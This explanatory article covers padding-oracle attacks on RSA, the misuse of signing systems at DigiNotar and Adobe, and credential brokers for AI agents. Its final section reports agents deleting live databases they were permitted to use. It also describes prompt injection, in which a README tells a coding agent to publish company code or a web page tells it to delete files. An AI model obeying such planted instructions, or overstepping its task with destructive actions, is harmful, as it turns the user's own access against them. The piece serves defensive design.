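A device that skips some of the checks answers yes more often, and the attacker still learns from each yes how the number begins. The strictest devices answer yes so rarely that the attack takes more than 300 times as many queries as it does against the ordinary check.

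The attack succeeded on five of the eight devices that the researchers could obtain, including RSA's SecurID 800. It failed on the other three because they checked padding so badly that they accepted many malformed messages, so a yes revealed little about the hidden number. For the vulnerable devices, the researchers used the query counts and each device's speed to calculate median attack times, which ranged from 89 seconds to 92 minutes. They could not afford an HSM, which cost about €20,000. But an HSM can do more than 1,000 RSA decryptions a second, so they estimated that even an attack needing 12 million queries would take only a little over three hours.

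The attack revealed the key that the device was importing. The researchers explain in their FAQ on the paper that it did not reveal the device's own private RSA key or the secret values from which an RSA token generates one-time passwords. A version based on Vaudenay's attack could recover a private key, but only one that a device had already exported in encrypted form. The attacker therefore misuses one key, which stays in the device, to extract another.

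The Estonian identity card had a similar weakness. Nobody could import keys to the card, but its official software wrote padding errors to a log file. Any application that leaked the log, or otherwise showed whether decryption had succeeded, could serve as an oracle. The card took 3.4 seconds per decryption with a 2,048-bit key, and Bardou and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about 27 hours to decrypt one message and about 103 hours to forge one signature. The card had a separate pair of keys for legally binding signatures.

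The researchers told the manufacturers about the attack more than a year before publishing it. Some manufacturers offered ways to reduce the risk and wanted the PKCS#11 standard to adopt safer encryption. Others thought their responsibility ended once their products complied with the standard. Threatpost's *Padding Oracle Crypto Research Prompts Confusion, Dissenting Opinions on Severity* reported that RSA's officials said the research broke no new ground, and that cryptographers disagreed. RSA also argued that anyone able to mount the attack could already import the key and read it with ordinary commands. That is true of an attacker who has full use of the device, but not of one who can reach only the import command, for example through a network service that passes encrypted keys to the device.

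### Web servers and Facebook's signature

On the web, the attacks targeted SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols that encrypt connections between browsers and servers. In the older way of starting a connection, the browser chose a secret and encrypted it with the server's public RSA key. Anyone who could decrypt that message could read the rest of the connection. After 1998, software makers kept the vulnerable padding and tried to stop their servers from revealing whether it was correct.

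In 2016, *DROWN*, by Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, showed how to get around these repairs using SSLv2, a 1995 protocol that browsers had long since abandoned. Researchers had broken SSLv2 almost immediately, but many administrators left it switched on because no modern browser would use it. If a server still accepted SSLv2 connections, an attacker could use its reactions as an oracle to decrypt modern connections protected by the same key. The SSLv2 server could be a different machine, so a company's old mail server could expose its up-to-date website if the two shared a key.

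To decrypt one connection, the attacker had to record about 1,000 of them, make 40,000 SSLv2 connections and do about 2^50 steps of calculation. *DROWN* reports that rented computers did the work in under eight hours for $440. Aviram and colleagues also scanned the internet and found that 33 percent of HTTPS servers were vulnerable, as were 22 percent of those with certificates that browsers trusted.

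A year later, Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that Bleichenbacher's original attack, with slight variations, still worked on current servers. They called it ROBOT, for "Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat". Paganini (2017) reported in *ROBOT Attack* that it affected 27 of the 100 most popular web domains, including Facebook and PayPal. The faulty products came from ten vendors, according to Young (2018) in *Return of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*.

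In *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, Böck, Somorovsky and Young demonstrated the attack by signing a message with the private key of facebook.com's certificate. This was possible because decrypting and signing are the same calculation in RSA, raising a number to a secret power. An attacker can use the oracle to "decrypt" the number that represents the message, as though it were a captured ciphertext, and the result is a valid signature. This takes more queries than an ordinary decryption because the chosen number does not start out with correct padding. For a 1,024-bit key, Bardou and colleagues had estimated an average of 203,000 queries for a signature, compared with 49,000 for an ordinary decryption.

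Some attackers get signatures by asking a signing service for them. Böck and colleagues got theirs by observing how a Facebook server reacted to malformed messages. This did not give them a copy of the key, so they would have had to repeat the attack for each further signature, and Facebook could stop them by repairing the server. The thieves who copied Microsoft's signing key could produce more signatures without repeating an attack, and repairing a server would not have stopped them.

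The harm this limited access allows depends partly on timing. If connections use RSA to exchange the secret, an attacker can record them and take as long as needed to decrypt them. Impersonating a server is harder because the server's signature must cover a random value the browser has just chosen, and the attacker has to forge that signature before the browser times out. Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack* describes this as difficult but possible for an attacker who can query several vulnerable servers at once.

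### When the delay gives the answer

A server that returns the same error in every case may still take slightly longer to handle one kind of message than another. In 2023, Hubert Kario of the software company Red Hat showed that attackers could use these timing differences as an oracle, and that most encryption software probably had such differences. He called the attack Marvin.

Kario first attacked two libraries that let Python programs use OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In one, the time taken by a 155-microsecond operation differed by about 0.6 microseconds depending on whether the padding was correct. This was enough to decrypt a message encrypted with a 1,024-bit key in about nine hours on an ordinary laptop, using Bleichenbacher's original method and 163,000 queries. In the other library, the difference was 7.5 microseconds and the attack took just under four hours. Both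 differences arose mainly because the library handled an error differently from a success.

The other causes were just as ordinary. In GnuTLS, the delay came from code that decided what to write in a debugging log. In the library used by Firefox, copying a decrypted secret through an internal PKCS#11 interface took a different amount of time than returning an error. A repair reduced that difference from about 5 microseconds to 60 nanoseconds, and the remaining difference probably came from the arithmetic. Software for large-number arithmetic usually drops leading zeros to save work, so it handles a smaller decrypted number slightly faster, a fault OpenSSL also had.

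Developers had often dismissed such small differences as impossible to measure because, Kario argued, their tests wrongly treated successive measurements as independent. By comparing pairs of measurements taken close together, Kario could detect differences of a few processor cycles from several kilometres away, through six routers. To detect a smaller delay, an attacker only has to take more measurements.

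In a 2025 talk, Kario said that Marvin affected more than 35 implementations besides OpenSSL, but there is no count of affected servers. Red Hat had no reason to believe that anyone had used the attack before the announcement in 2023. It estimated that, in the worst case for the victim, attacking a real TLS server from the same local network would take a couple of hours if the server used a vulnerable version of Firefox's library and a few days if it used OpenSSL.

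### Why the repairs kept failing

Most repairs left the padding check in place and tried to hide its result. This works only if every later step behaves identically whether the padding is right or wrong, including the arithmetic, the error handling, the logging and any program that calls the library. Different people usually write these parts. Kario summarized the OpenSSL case by saying that "the vulnerability was in the integration, not the low level implementation."

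The old padding stayed in use for compatibility. A safer format, OAEP, has existed since 1998 but was never adopted for key exchange in SSL and TLS. The designers of JSON Web Tokens, a much later format for login credentials, included the old padding although its problems were well known by then. According to Red Hat, certification under the US government standard for cryptographic hardware requires protection against this kind of leak only at Level 4, the highest level.

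The flaw was still being found in 2025 and 2026. Red Hat's list of affected software includes fixes to Java and Ruby from 2025. Red Hat also warns that most applications that rely on OpenSSL have workarounds rather than complete fixes, and may still be vulnerable when used with an HSM or smart card. This is probably because the workaround is in OpenSSL's own decryption code, which isn't used when a separate device does the decrypting. Keeping the key in hardware can then leave the application more exposed to this attack than keeping it in software.

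In 2026, NIST's *CVE-2026-42768* described another Bleichenbacher oracle in OpenSSL, in functions that decrypt secure email. An attacker who could submit messages and observe the error codes or the output could use the victim's private key to decrypt or sign messages. The attacks also now need fewer queries. In November 2026, García Escartín's *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge* showed that someone who already knows the last three bytes of a message may need only one query for each remaining bit, the fewest that yes-or-no answers allow. This requires an oracle that checks only the first two bytes, and stricter oracles take several queries per bit.

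### What removes the flaw

The surest remedy is to stop decrypting messages in the old format. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed the RSA key exchange, and Red Hat recommends disabling it on servers that still run older versions. The key's owner has to do this everywhere the key is used, because a mail server that shares the website's key can still give attackers an oracle. Red Hat says the owner probably doesn't need a new certificate, because the attack doesn't reveal the private key.

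If a system must keep using RSA for encryption, OAEP makes the attack much harder, but careless programming can still make it possible. Some implementations of OAEP reveal whether the first byte of the decrypted number is zero, and an attacker can then decrypt a message with as few as one query per bit of the key. The arithmetic delays that Kario found in OpenSSL and Firefox's library affected OAEP too. The device must also refuse the old padding for the same key. Bardou and colleagues encrypted a key with OAEP and still recovered it from the RSA SecurID, because the device would also try to decrypt the message using the old padding.

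When the encryption uses a shared secret key, as in Vaudenay's attack, the remedy is authenticated encryption, which adds a check that nobody has altered the message. The receiver rejects any altered ciphertext, whatever its padding, so an attacker learns nothing about the hidden text from the rejection.

Some systems cannot give up the old RSA padding. For these, Kario proposed that when the padding is wrong, the software should return a false message, calculated from the ciphertext and the private key, instead of reporting an error. In an earlier version of this idea, the device made up a new random key each time. Bardou and colleagues had pointed out that an attacker could submit the same ciphertext twice and see whether the result changed. Kario's method always gives the same false message for a given ciphertext, so that test fails. The method still depends on arithmetic that takes the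 same time for every number, and when Firefox's library adopted it, the 60-nanosecond delay remained.

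## What can an attacker do who can have anything signed but never sees the key?

Such an attacker can usually do whatever a signature from the key's owner would allow, and the signatures can remain useful long after the attacker loses access. An intruder who takes over a computer that is allowed to request signatures can simply request them, unlike the researchers who forged Facebook's signature. In 2011 an intruder did this at a Dutch company, and one of the resulting signatures was enough to expose the email of perhaps 300,000 people in Iran.

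### What a secure signature guarantees

A signing oracle, in cryptography, is a system that will sign data an attacker chooses. Some signers are meant to work this way. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, give the example of a notary public, who has to sign more or less any document a client brings in. They wanted signatures that would stay secure even for such a signer, and their definition of security became the standard one.

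The definition describes a game in which the attacker knows the public key and asks the signer to sign messages m₁, …, m_q, choosing each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on any message it did not ask the signer to sign. A signature scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing time has more than a negligible chance of winning. More precisely, the attacker's computing time may grow at most polynomially in k, a number that sets the length of the keys, and for every polynomial p, the chance of winning must be below 1/p(k) once k is large enough.

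The attacker wins even if the new message is gibberish, though a forged signature on gibberish might be only a minor nuisance to the owner. It would be worse if the attacker could sign a particular message picked in advance, worse still if they had a method for signing any message, and worst if they could calculate the private key. A scheme that prevents the attacker from forging a signature on any new message also prevents these worse attacks.

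Several earlier schemes failed this test, and some let an attacker recover the key itself. In a scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979, the private key is a pair of large primes and the public key is their product, n. The signature on a message M is a square root of M, meaning a number y such that y² leaves the remainder M when divided by n. An attacker can pick a number x and ask for a signature on x². That number usually has four square roots, and the signer can't tell which one the attacker picked. About half the time, the signer returns a y that is neither x nor n − x, and the greatest common divisor of x + y and n is then one of the secret primes.

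In Rabin's signature scheme, an attacker facing the public key n = 77 might pick x = 9. The attacker asks for a signature on 9² = 81, which leaves the remainder 4 when divided by 77. If the signer returns 2, the attacker adds 9 and 2 to get 11, which is one of the two primes that make up 77. A couple of requests are usually enough to extract the key. Rabin noticed this problem himself and suggested adding random digits to each message before signing it.

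RSA, the other well-known scheme of the time, had a milder weakness that let an attacker forge signatures but not recover the key. In basic RSA, the signature on the product of two numbers is the product of their signatures. An attacker who wants a message signed that the owner would refuse can therefore ask for signatures on two harmless-looking numbers whose product is that message, then multiply the signatures. Requiring messages to follow a strict format makes this much harder, because the two numbers will rarely be valid messages.

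Many researchers thought that nobody could do better and still prove the result. A typical security proof contains a recipe for using any successful forger to find the secret primes. But a signer who signs anything on request can do everything a forger can, so it seemed that an attacker could apply the recipe to the signer and find the primes. Goldwasser and colleagues avoided this problem by designing a scheme in which the recipe works on a forger but not on the real signer.

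Their definition does not cover harm done with signatures the signer granted. They say that getting a valid signature from its owner is no more a forgery than passing around an authentic handwritten one. A signature scheme can therefore fully meet the definition even while an intruder uses it to sign a thousand malicious programs.

The definition still helps the owner after a break-in. If the key never left the HSM and the scheme is secure, the HSM must have made every bad signature, so a complete record of what it signed includes them all. If a thief had copied the key, the owner would have no way to compile such a record.

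### DigiNotar

When a browser connects to a website, it must check that the public key it receives belongs to that site. It does this using a certificate, which is a statement of who owns the key, signed by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers come with a list of authorities to trust. An attacker who can get one of them to certify the attacker's public key as Google's can convincingly impersonate Google.

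DigiNotar was on those lists. It also issued certificates for Dutch government services and for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the Dutch security company Fox-IT for the Dutch interior ministry, reconstructs the break-in at DigiNotar.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a networked HSM inside a heavily secured room. The HSM would use a key only after someone had activated it with a smartcard and a PIN. On 17 June 2011 the intruder got into two web servers that were running outdated software, and by 1 July had worked through the network to the eight servers that issued certificates. Prins (2011) noted in an interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, that a single username and weak password opened all eight.

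The smartcards could still have stopped the intruder, who could not use an inactive key. But certificate authorities regularly publish signed lists of the certificates they have revoked, meaning declared invalid before their expiry date. DigiNotar's software produced these lists automatically, so it needed the keys to be active all the time. This meant the intruder could also use them to sign fraudulent certificates.

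The intruder first tried to issue a certificate on 2 July and spent the next week experimenting, partly with scripts written in the certificate software's programming language. The first success came on 10 July, when the HSM signed 283 false certificates in less than eleven hours. It signed 248 more on 18 and 20 July. Of the 531 certificates, 26 were for Google's sites in general, 25 were for the CIA's and 22 were for Skype's. The investigators found signs that the intruder may also have tried to use the HSM directly, but they described no theft of a key.

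DigiNotar discovered some of the certificates on 19 July, when its staff repaired a routine test that had stopped working. It revoked the ones it could find, and by the end of the month it believed it had the break-in under control. The last trace of the intruder in its network dates from 24 July.

The large-scale attack in Iran began on 4 August. It used a Google certificate that DigiNotar had missed and that was valid for two years. Someone redirected Iranian users to an imitation of Google, probably by feeding false addresses to the servers that browsers use to find websites. Many browsers then checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. The server had no record of it and returned "good", the standard response in such cases. By 29 August it had sent this response 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses. About 95 percent of the requests came from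 Iran.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues treat the number of addresses as a very rough guide to the number of people, because several people can share one address and some old browsers never checked certificates. They think the attacker could most likely read the victims' Gmail. The attacker could also have captured passwords and login cookies, used them to return to the mailboxes later, and reset the victims' passwords on Facebook and Twitter.

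A single signature made all this possible. The HSM had signed a certificate for a key that the attacker already held, and the attacker could copy both to any computer and use them there without sending DigiNotar another request. Blocking the attacker's access to the HSM therefore did not stop the attack, even though DigiNotar's own signing key had never left the HSM.

The intruder could have done more harm with a certificate that allows its holder to issue further certificates, which would have made the intruder a certificate authority. Of the 531 false certificates, 187 had "Root CA" in their names, as if they were of this kind. The investigators recovered 333 certificates and found none that allowed this, but they could not rule it out for the others.

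### Why DigiNotar could not list the damage

DigiNotar's HSM had protected its keys, so in principle there was a complete list of everything the keys had signed, but DigiNotar could not produce it. The intruder had full control of the servers that issued certificates and had deleted records from the logs on their disks. The HSM kept its own short log but lost it whenever someone turned the device off. DigiNotar had not followed the manufacturer's recommendation to store a copy on a separate server. It also could not provide records of when staff had used smartcards to activate the keys.

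The surviving logs contained the names on the certificates but not their serial numbers, which DigiNotar needed to revoke them. The investigators could not find a certificate or a serial number for 198 of the 531. They also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Some of those may have come from software errors, but at least one belonged to the false certificate used in Iran. Prins wrote in September 2011 that there was no indication of more than 531 false certificates, although he thought more were possible. A year later, the final report stated that the total could not be verified.

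DigiNotar learned of the certificate used in Iran from one of the victims. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's sites, and on 28 August an Iranian user posted the resulting warning on a Google forum. DigiNotar's software had no record of the certificate, so to revoke it, staff had to create another with the same serial number and revoke that one. On 1 September DigiNotar changed its server to report any certificate missing from its records as revoked instead of valid.

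This dealt with the unknown certificates, but the genuine ones remained suspect, even those issued before the break-in. The software may have been able to produce a certificate with the same serial number, dates and other contents as an older, genuine one, but a different public key. The Dutch government and most browser makers withdrew their trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

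The investigators cleared only one group of keys, which DigiNotar used for certificates in retail card payments. The smartcard for those keys had reportedly been in a vault throughout the break-in. All the keys were in the same kind of hardware, so the difference was that DigiNotar could account for this card.

### Adobe

Software companies sign their programs so that Windows and antivirus products can tell who made them. In September 2012 Adobe announced that someone had obtained its signature on malicious programs. *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012) quotes Adobe's explanation. The attackers had taken over a build server, a computer that turns source code into finished software. The server could request signatures from Adobe's signing system but had no other rights in it. The attackers sent requests the same way the server did for genuine software, and the signing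 service granted them.

The key stayed in its HSM. When SecurityWeek asked whether anyone had stolen the certificates, an Adobe spokesperson answered, "Definitely not!" (*Adobe Revoking Code Signing Certificate Used To Sign Malware*). The build server had access to the source code of only one product, and Adobe found no sign that the attackers had changed that code. Adobe had limited the server's access to signatures much less tightly, since the signing service did not check that the files it received were Adobe's.

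Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) lists two malicious tools made up of three files, which the service signed on 25 and 26 July. One tool collected scrambled passwords from Windows computers, and one of its two files was an ordinary encryption library. The other tool was an add-on for web servers.

The Next Web's *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (2012) gave a much larger number in an update on the evening of the announcement, crediting the security company F-Secure with a count of more than 5,000 pieces of malware signed with the certificate. F-Secure's own post the next day, Sean's *Adobe Cert Used to Sign Malware* (2012), does not support this. It gives the same count as Adobe, two tools in three files, and adds that F-Secure had not seen any of the signed files among its customers. Three is the better figure, but it counts only the files that came to light. An analyst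 at another security company, BitDefender, told Computerwoche that nobody could be sure there were no others.

Dealing with even three files took Adobe a lot of work. It shut down its signing system within minutes of receiving one of the tools, then had to re-sign its current products with a new certificate and get customers to install the updates. The affected programs included Photoshop, Illustrator, Dreamweaver and Flash Player, according to a list on Vulners, a database of security flaws. Adobe waited a week before revoking the old certificate so that companies with many computers could prepare.

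Adobe revoked the certificate only for software signed after 10 July, about two weeks before the known misuse, so signatures on older programs stayed valid. It could do this because it had a good idea of when the attackers had reached the build server. DigiNotar had no reliable cutoff date, because the intruder might have given false certificates the dates of genuine ones.

Revocation did not stop the malicious tools from running, however. Adobe found in tests that they still ran on a Windows computer whose owner had marked the certificate as untrusted, and it advised administrators to block the files individually. Signatures on programs and certificates can at least be formally revoked, but a signature that moves money may have done all its harm before anyone notices it.

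### What a stolen key adds

Other attackers have signed malware with keys they had copied. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Parts of it carried valid signatures from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, whose keys the attackers are generally thought to have stolen. *Subvert Trust Controls*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue of attackers' methods, lists many groups that have signed malware this way. One of them, CopyKittens, signed a program with a certificate stolen from the company AI Squared.

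Schneier's *Signed Malware* reproduces a report on researchers who searched systematically for malware signed with compromised certificates. They found 189 pieces with valid signatures, the earliest from 2003. When they presented their results, 109 of the certificates were still valid. The report doesn't separate stolen keys from misused signing systems, but either way many owners had not revoked their certificates, perhaps because they didn't know about the misuse.

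A thief who has the key itself, as in the Microsoft case, can go on signing without returning to the victim. This matters to criminals who keep changing their malware to evade antivirus products. The thief can also sell the key, or wait a year before using it. Adobe's attackers, by contrast, could not sign anything new once Adobe shut down its signing service.

An attacker who needs only a few signatures gains much less by also stealing the key. Windows treats a signature the same way whether it was made with a stolen key or by the owner's HSM, and anyone can copy a signed file as often as they like. Stuxnet needed signatures on only a handful of files, so its makers could probably have managed with a few minutes' access to each company's signing system, as long as nobody noticed the requests.

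### The rule that keys must stay in hardware

The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, changed its rules to make code-signing keys harder to steal. Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022) explains the change. Previously, the holder of an ordinary code-signing certificate could create its key in software, where it was easy to copy. Since 1 June 2023, the holder has had to create and store the key in certified hardware that will not export it. The hardware can belong to the holder, a cloud provider or a signing service.

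Adobe already kept its key in an HSM in 2012, so a rule requiring this would not have prevented the misuse there. Two attacks made public in May 2026 show how malicious software can get valid credentials without a stolen signing key.

In one case, criminals became customers of Microsoft's Artifact Signing, a service that supplies software makers with short-lived certificates. Microsoft (2026) reported that a group it calls Fox Tempest had used hundreds of Azure accounts to create more than a thousand certificates. Microsoft told The Hacker News (2026) that the group very likely passed the identity checks with stolen American and Canadian identities. The group then ran a website where other criminals could upload malware and have it signed for $5,000 to $9,000. The signed files were disguised as well-known programs such as Microsoft Teams and Webex, and some of them installed ransomware.

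Fox Tempest convinced the signing service that it was a legitimate customer, so it didn't need to steal a key or break into a software company. From then on, its requests looked like any other customer's. Microsoft found and revoked more than a thousand of its certificates, but the group kept opening new accounts. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) describes how the group adapted to each countermeasure and, in February 2026, moved its customers to rented virtual computers. Microsoft took down the group's website and other infrastructure in May.

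The other attack hit npm, the public library from which JavaScript programmers download packages of code. A package on npm can carry provenance, a signed record of which automated system built it. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. According to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, one of those packages has more than 12.7 million downloads a week. The attackers released the malicious versions through TanStack's own system, so every one had valid provenance. CybelAngel calls this the first documented case of its kind.

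This attack mixed extraction with misuse. Security Boulevard (2026) reports that the attackers used the release system's own login token, which they must have obtained while the system was running. The packages looked genuine because they had come from TanStack's release system. The malware then spread to packages from other publishers, including the AI company Mistral, and gave them build records that also appeared valid. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the security company StepSecurity explains that such a record shows which system built a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended".

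The personal blog AutoDoc Security Notes compares the TanStack attack with one on Axios, another JavaScript package, in which someone stole a publishing token and uploaded malicious versions by hand. Genuine Axios releases come with a build record, but the malicious ones had none, so a programmer who checked could have spotted them. The malicious TanStack packages all had build records and would have passed the same check. The attacker who only stole a token and worked outside the normal release system was therefore easier to detect than the attackers who worked through it.

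### Did the rule reduce the harm or move it?

It probably did some of each. A thief can no longer copy a new code-signing key from a programmer's laptop and use it quietly for years. An attacker now has to keep sending signing requests, which the owner can cut off. Fox Tempest's prices suggest that signatures have become hard enough to get that criminals will pay thousands of dollars for them, and that the supply is reliable enough to support a business.

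The attacks of 2026 targeted the identity checks and release systems that decide which requests to grant. The hardware rule does not protect these. There is also no good count of signed malware from before and after June 2023, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Public certificate logs and shorter certificate lifetimes have also come into use since DigiNotar, so the effect of hardware alone is hard to isolate.

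Adobe's 2012 fix went further than the later rule. Adobe's key was already in an HSM, so moving it to safer hardware would have achieved little. SecurityWeek reported that people at the temporary signing service checked offline that each file was a valid Adobe product before it was signed. This was slower, but it would have caught a password-stealing tool sent from a trusted build server.

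## What can an AI agent do with credentials it never sees?

An AI agent can still do most of what a hidden credential allows, because it can ask the program that holds the credential to use it. Hiding a password from an agent stops the agent from leaking it or using it elsewhere, but the agent can still request the deletion of a database that the password opens. News reports from 2026 describe agents wiping live databases that they had permission to use.

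### How a credential broker works

Suppose a company wants an agent to file bug reports on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub accepts requests from programs that present an access token, a long string of characters that works like a password. The simplest arrangement is to give the agent the token. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "authorization by exposure". It cites an audit that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 add-on skills for AI agents.

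A credential broker adds the real credential to an agent's request, so that the agent never sees it. To file a bug report on GitHub, for example, the agent writes its request as usual, but with a placeholder where the token should be. The request goes first to the broker, which runs somewhere the agent can't access. The broker checks which agent is asking and whether that agent may use this credential. A stricter broker also checks what the request would do. If the checks pass, the broker replaces the placeholder with the token, sends the request to GitHub and passes the reply back to the agent.

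Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* described a system of this kind in April 2026, a service that runs agents for customers over long tasks. In the first version, a single container (a self-contained computing environment) held the customer's credentials, the code written by Anthropic's Claude model, and the harness, a program that calls the model and passes its commands to tools. An attacker who could get a malicious instruction in front of Claude only had to persuade it to read its own environment to steal the credentials. The attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions and assign work to those sessions.

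Anthropic's engineers moved the tokens out of reach of the sandbox, the isolated environment where Claude's code runs, instead of limiting what each token could do. Anthropic objected that limiting tokens relies on guessing what Claude can't achieve with a limited token, which gets riskier as models improve. For Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, the service uses the token while setting up the sandbox, and Claude can then download and upload code without handling the token. For other tools, a vault outside the sandbox holds the tokens. Claude's requests go to a proxy, which identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service, without Claude or the harness ever receiving the credential.

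This design prevents the theft that worried Anthropic, because an attacker who takes over the agent finds no token to copy. However, Anthropic doesn't describe any check on the content of requests. If Claude used a permitted tool to delete a customer's records, the proxy as described would fetch the credential and make the call. Anthropic or its customers may check requests elsewhere, and the outside service may refuse some. But the proxy alone offers the same protection as Adobe's signing service in 2012, which kept its key safe but signed whatever a recognized server sent.

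Limits on what the token permits therefore still matter after the owner has hidden it from the agent. A token that only permits reading bug reports can't be used to delete code, no matter who sends the request or how capable the agent is.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Storing the password securely does not solve this second problem, which is older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the software architect Norm Hardy, illustrates it with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there.

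Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there. The compiler overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The compiler had authority both from its customer and from its own permission to write in the directory, but it could not specify which it was using for a particular file.

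Checking the file name would not have been a good solution, because customers had legitimate reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive file in its directory. Tymshare's engineers added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not make the compiler write to it.

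Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the confused deputy problem to four conditions. A user lacks some permission, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the permission as a result. None requires a stolen credential. Gallo notes that making a token work only for its rightful holder doesn't solve the problem, because that restricts who can use the token but not why. Keeping the token inside a broker doesn't solve it either, for the same reason.

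Gallo proposes that permissions should travel with a request and never grow. If C₀ is the set of permissions that the original request carried, and C₁, C₂ and so on are the permissions available at each later step, then every set must be contained in the one before it:

C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ …

A compiler working on a customer's request could then use only the customer's permissions, which did not include writing to the billing file. The rule requires reliable proof of which request caused each step, and Gallo leaves how to construct that proof to other work.

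### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent can become a confused deputy just by reading a web page, an email, a file or other material with instructions hidden in it. Using hidden instructions this way is called prompt injection. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack through outside material as one in which the agent follows instructions from an unauthorized source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

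Yu and colleagues describe a coding agent with access to a company's GitHub account. The agent opens a README, the introductory file in most software projects, and finds an instruction to upload code to a public page. Whoever wrote the README has no right to publish the company's code, but the agent has the access to do it. If the agent obeys, it uses its own access on behalf of someone without permission, as Hardy's compiler did.

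The agent is harder to fix than the compiler. Hardy could describe a system in which each file came with its own permission, but a language model receives both its user's request and the README as text, and either can influence what it does next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes methods of marking some text as data or training models to prioritise instructions, but says that these impose a distinction the technology does not itself make. It suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC's author advised designers to reduce the risk and impact of these attacks rather than hope for a complete fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

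A credential broker limits the harm an attacker can do by planting instructions in a README. If the agent held the token itself, those instructions could get it to send the token to the attacker, who could then use it from any computer. With a broker, the attacker has to get the agent to send each harmful request, and can do so only while the agent has access.

The broker may be unable to recognize those requests. Siu and colleagues give the example of a command to delete file number 13, which looks identical whether the user asked for a clean-up or a malicious web page told the agent to destroy data. To tell the difference, a broker would need to know which text caused the agent to send the command and whether the deletion serves the user's goal. Nobody can determine this simply by inspecting a neural network. Siu and colleagues define functions that would provide this information, but present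 them as theoretical requirements that real defenses can only approximate. Gallo's rule would not solve this problem either, because the user's original request may well have included permission to delete files.

A broker can more easily enforce a fixed list of permitted actions. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, simulated an organization with 8,100 possible actions, in which agents hand parts of their work to helper agents. When the agents shared one broad credential, an attacker who took over a helper could reach all 8,100 actions. When a broker instead gave each helper a permit for its own task and checked every request against that permit, the attacker could reach an average of 1.5 actions across 2,000 random scenarios.

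The two researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Their result also follows largely from the setup, since 1.5 actions was the average size of a helper's task. A company would get a similar reduction only if it could list in advance the few actions that each agent needs. An attacker who can reach only one action can still do great harm if that action is deleting a customer's records. Still, many companies probably have far less protection than this. Dantuluri and Sundi found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used toolkits for building agents, do not confine agents this way by default.

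Permitted actions can also do harm in combination, as the commands of security modules did. An agent that may read a customer list and send email can send the list to a stranger with two requests that are each permitted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends deciding whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it, instead of giving the agent broad access at the start. But it lists how to limit the combined effect of actions among the main unsolved problems.

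### Tying each use to an approval

Yu and colleagues designed the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) so that every use of a credential requires a user's approval. They want an untrusted agent to be able to cause an operation without gaining reusable authority, which they define as "the capability to cause more than one invocation of operations" at a service. The agent might gain that authority by holding the secret itself or something derived from it that the service accepts, such as a login token.

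They call the same two dangers extraction and misuse, and list four core properties that together rule out both. First, every operation must trace back to an approval by the user. Second, an approval must cover one specific operation, so that nobody can apply it to a different one. Third, use must stay within the limits the user approved, such as an expiry date. These three rule out misuse, meaning anything the user did not explicitly authorize. The fourth rules out extraction by requiring the secret to stay hidden even from an attacker who controls the agent.

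Yu and colleagues used public documentation to compare existing systems against these requirements. Aegis and IronClaw are open-source projects that keep credentials away from agents, and the Claude Agent SDK is Anthropic's toolkit for building agents.

| Arrangement | Secret stays hidden from a hijacked agent | Each use traces to the user's approval | Approval covers one specific operation | Use stays within approved limits |
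|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds the token | No | No | No | No |
| Aegis | Yes | No | No | No |
| IronClaw | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude Agent SDK proxy | Depends on setup | No | No | No |
| SUDP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

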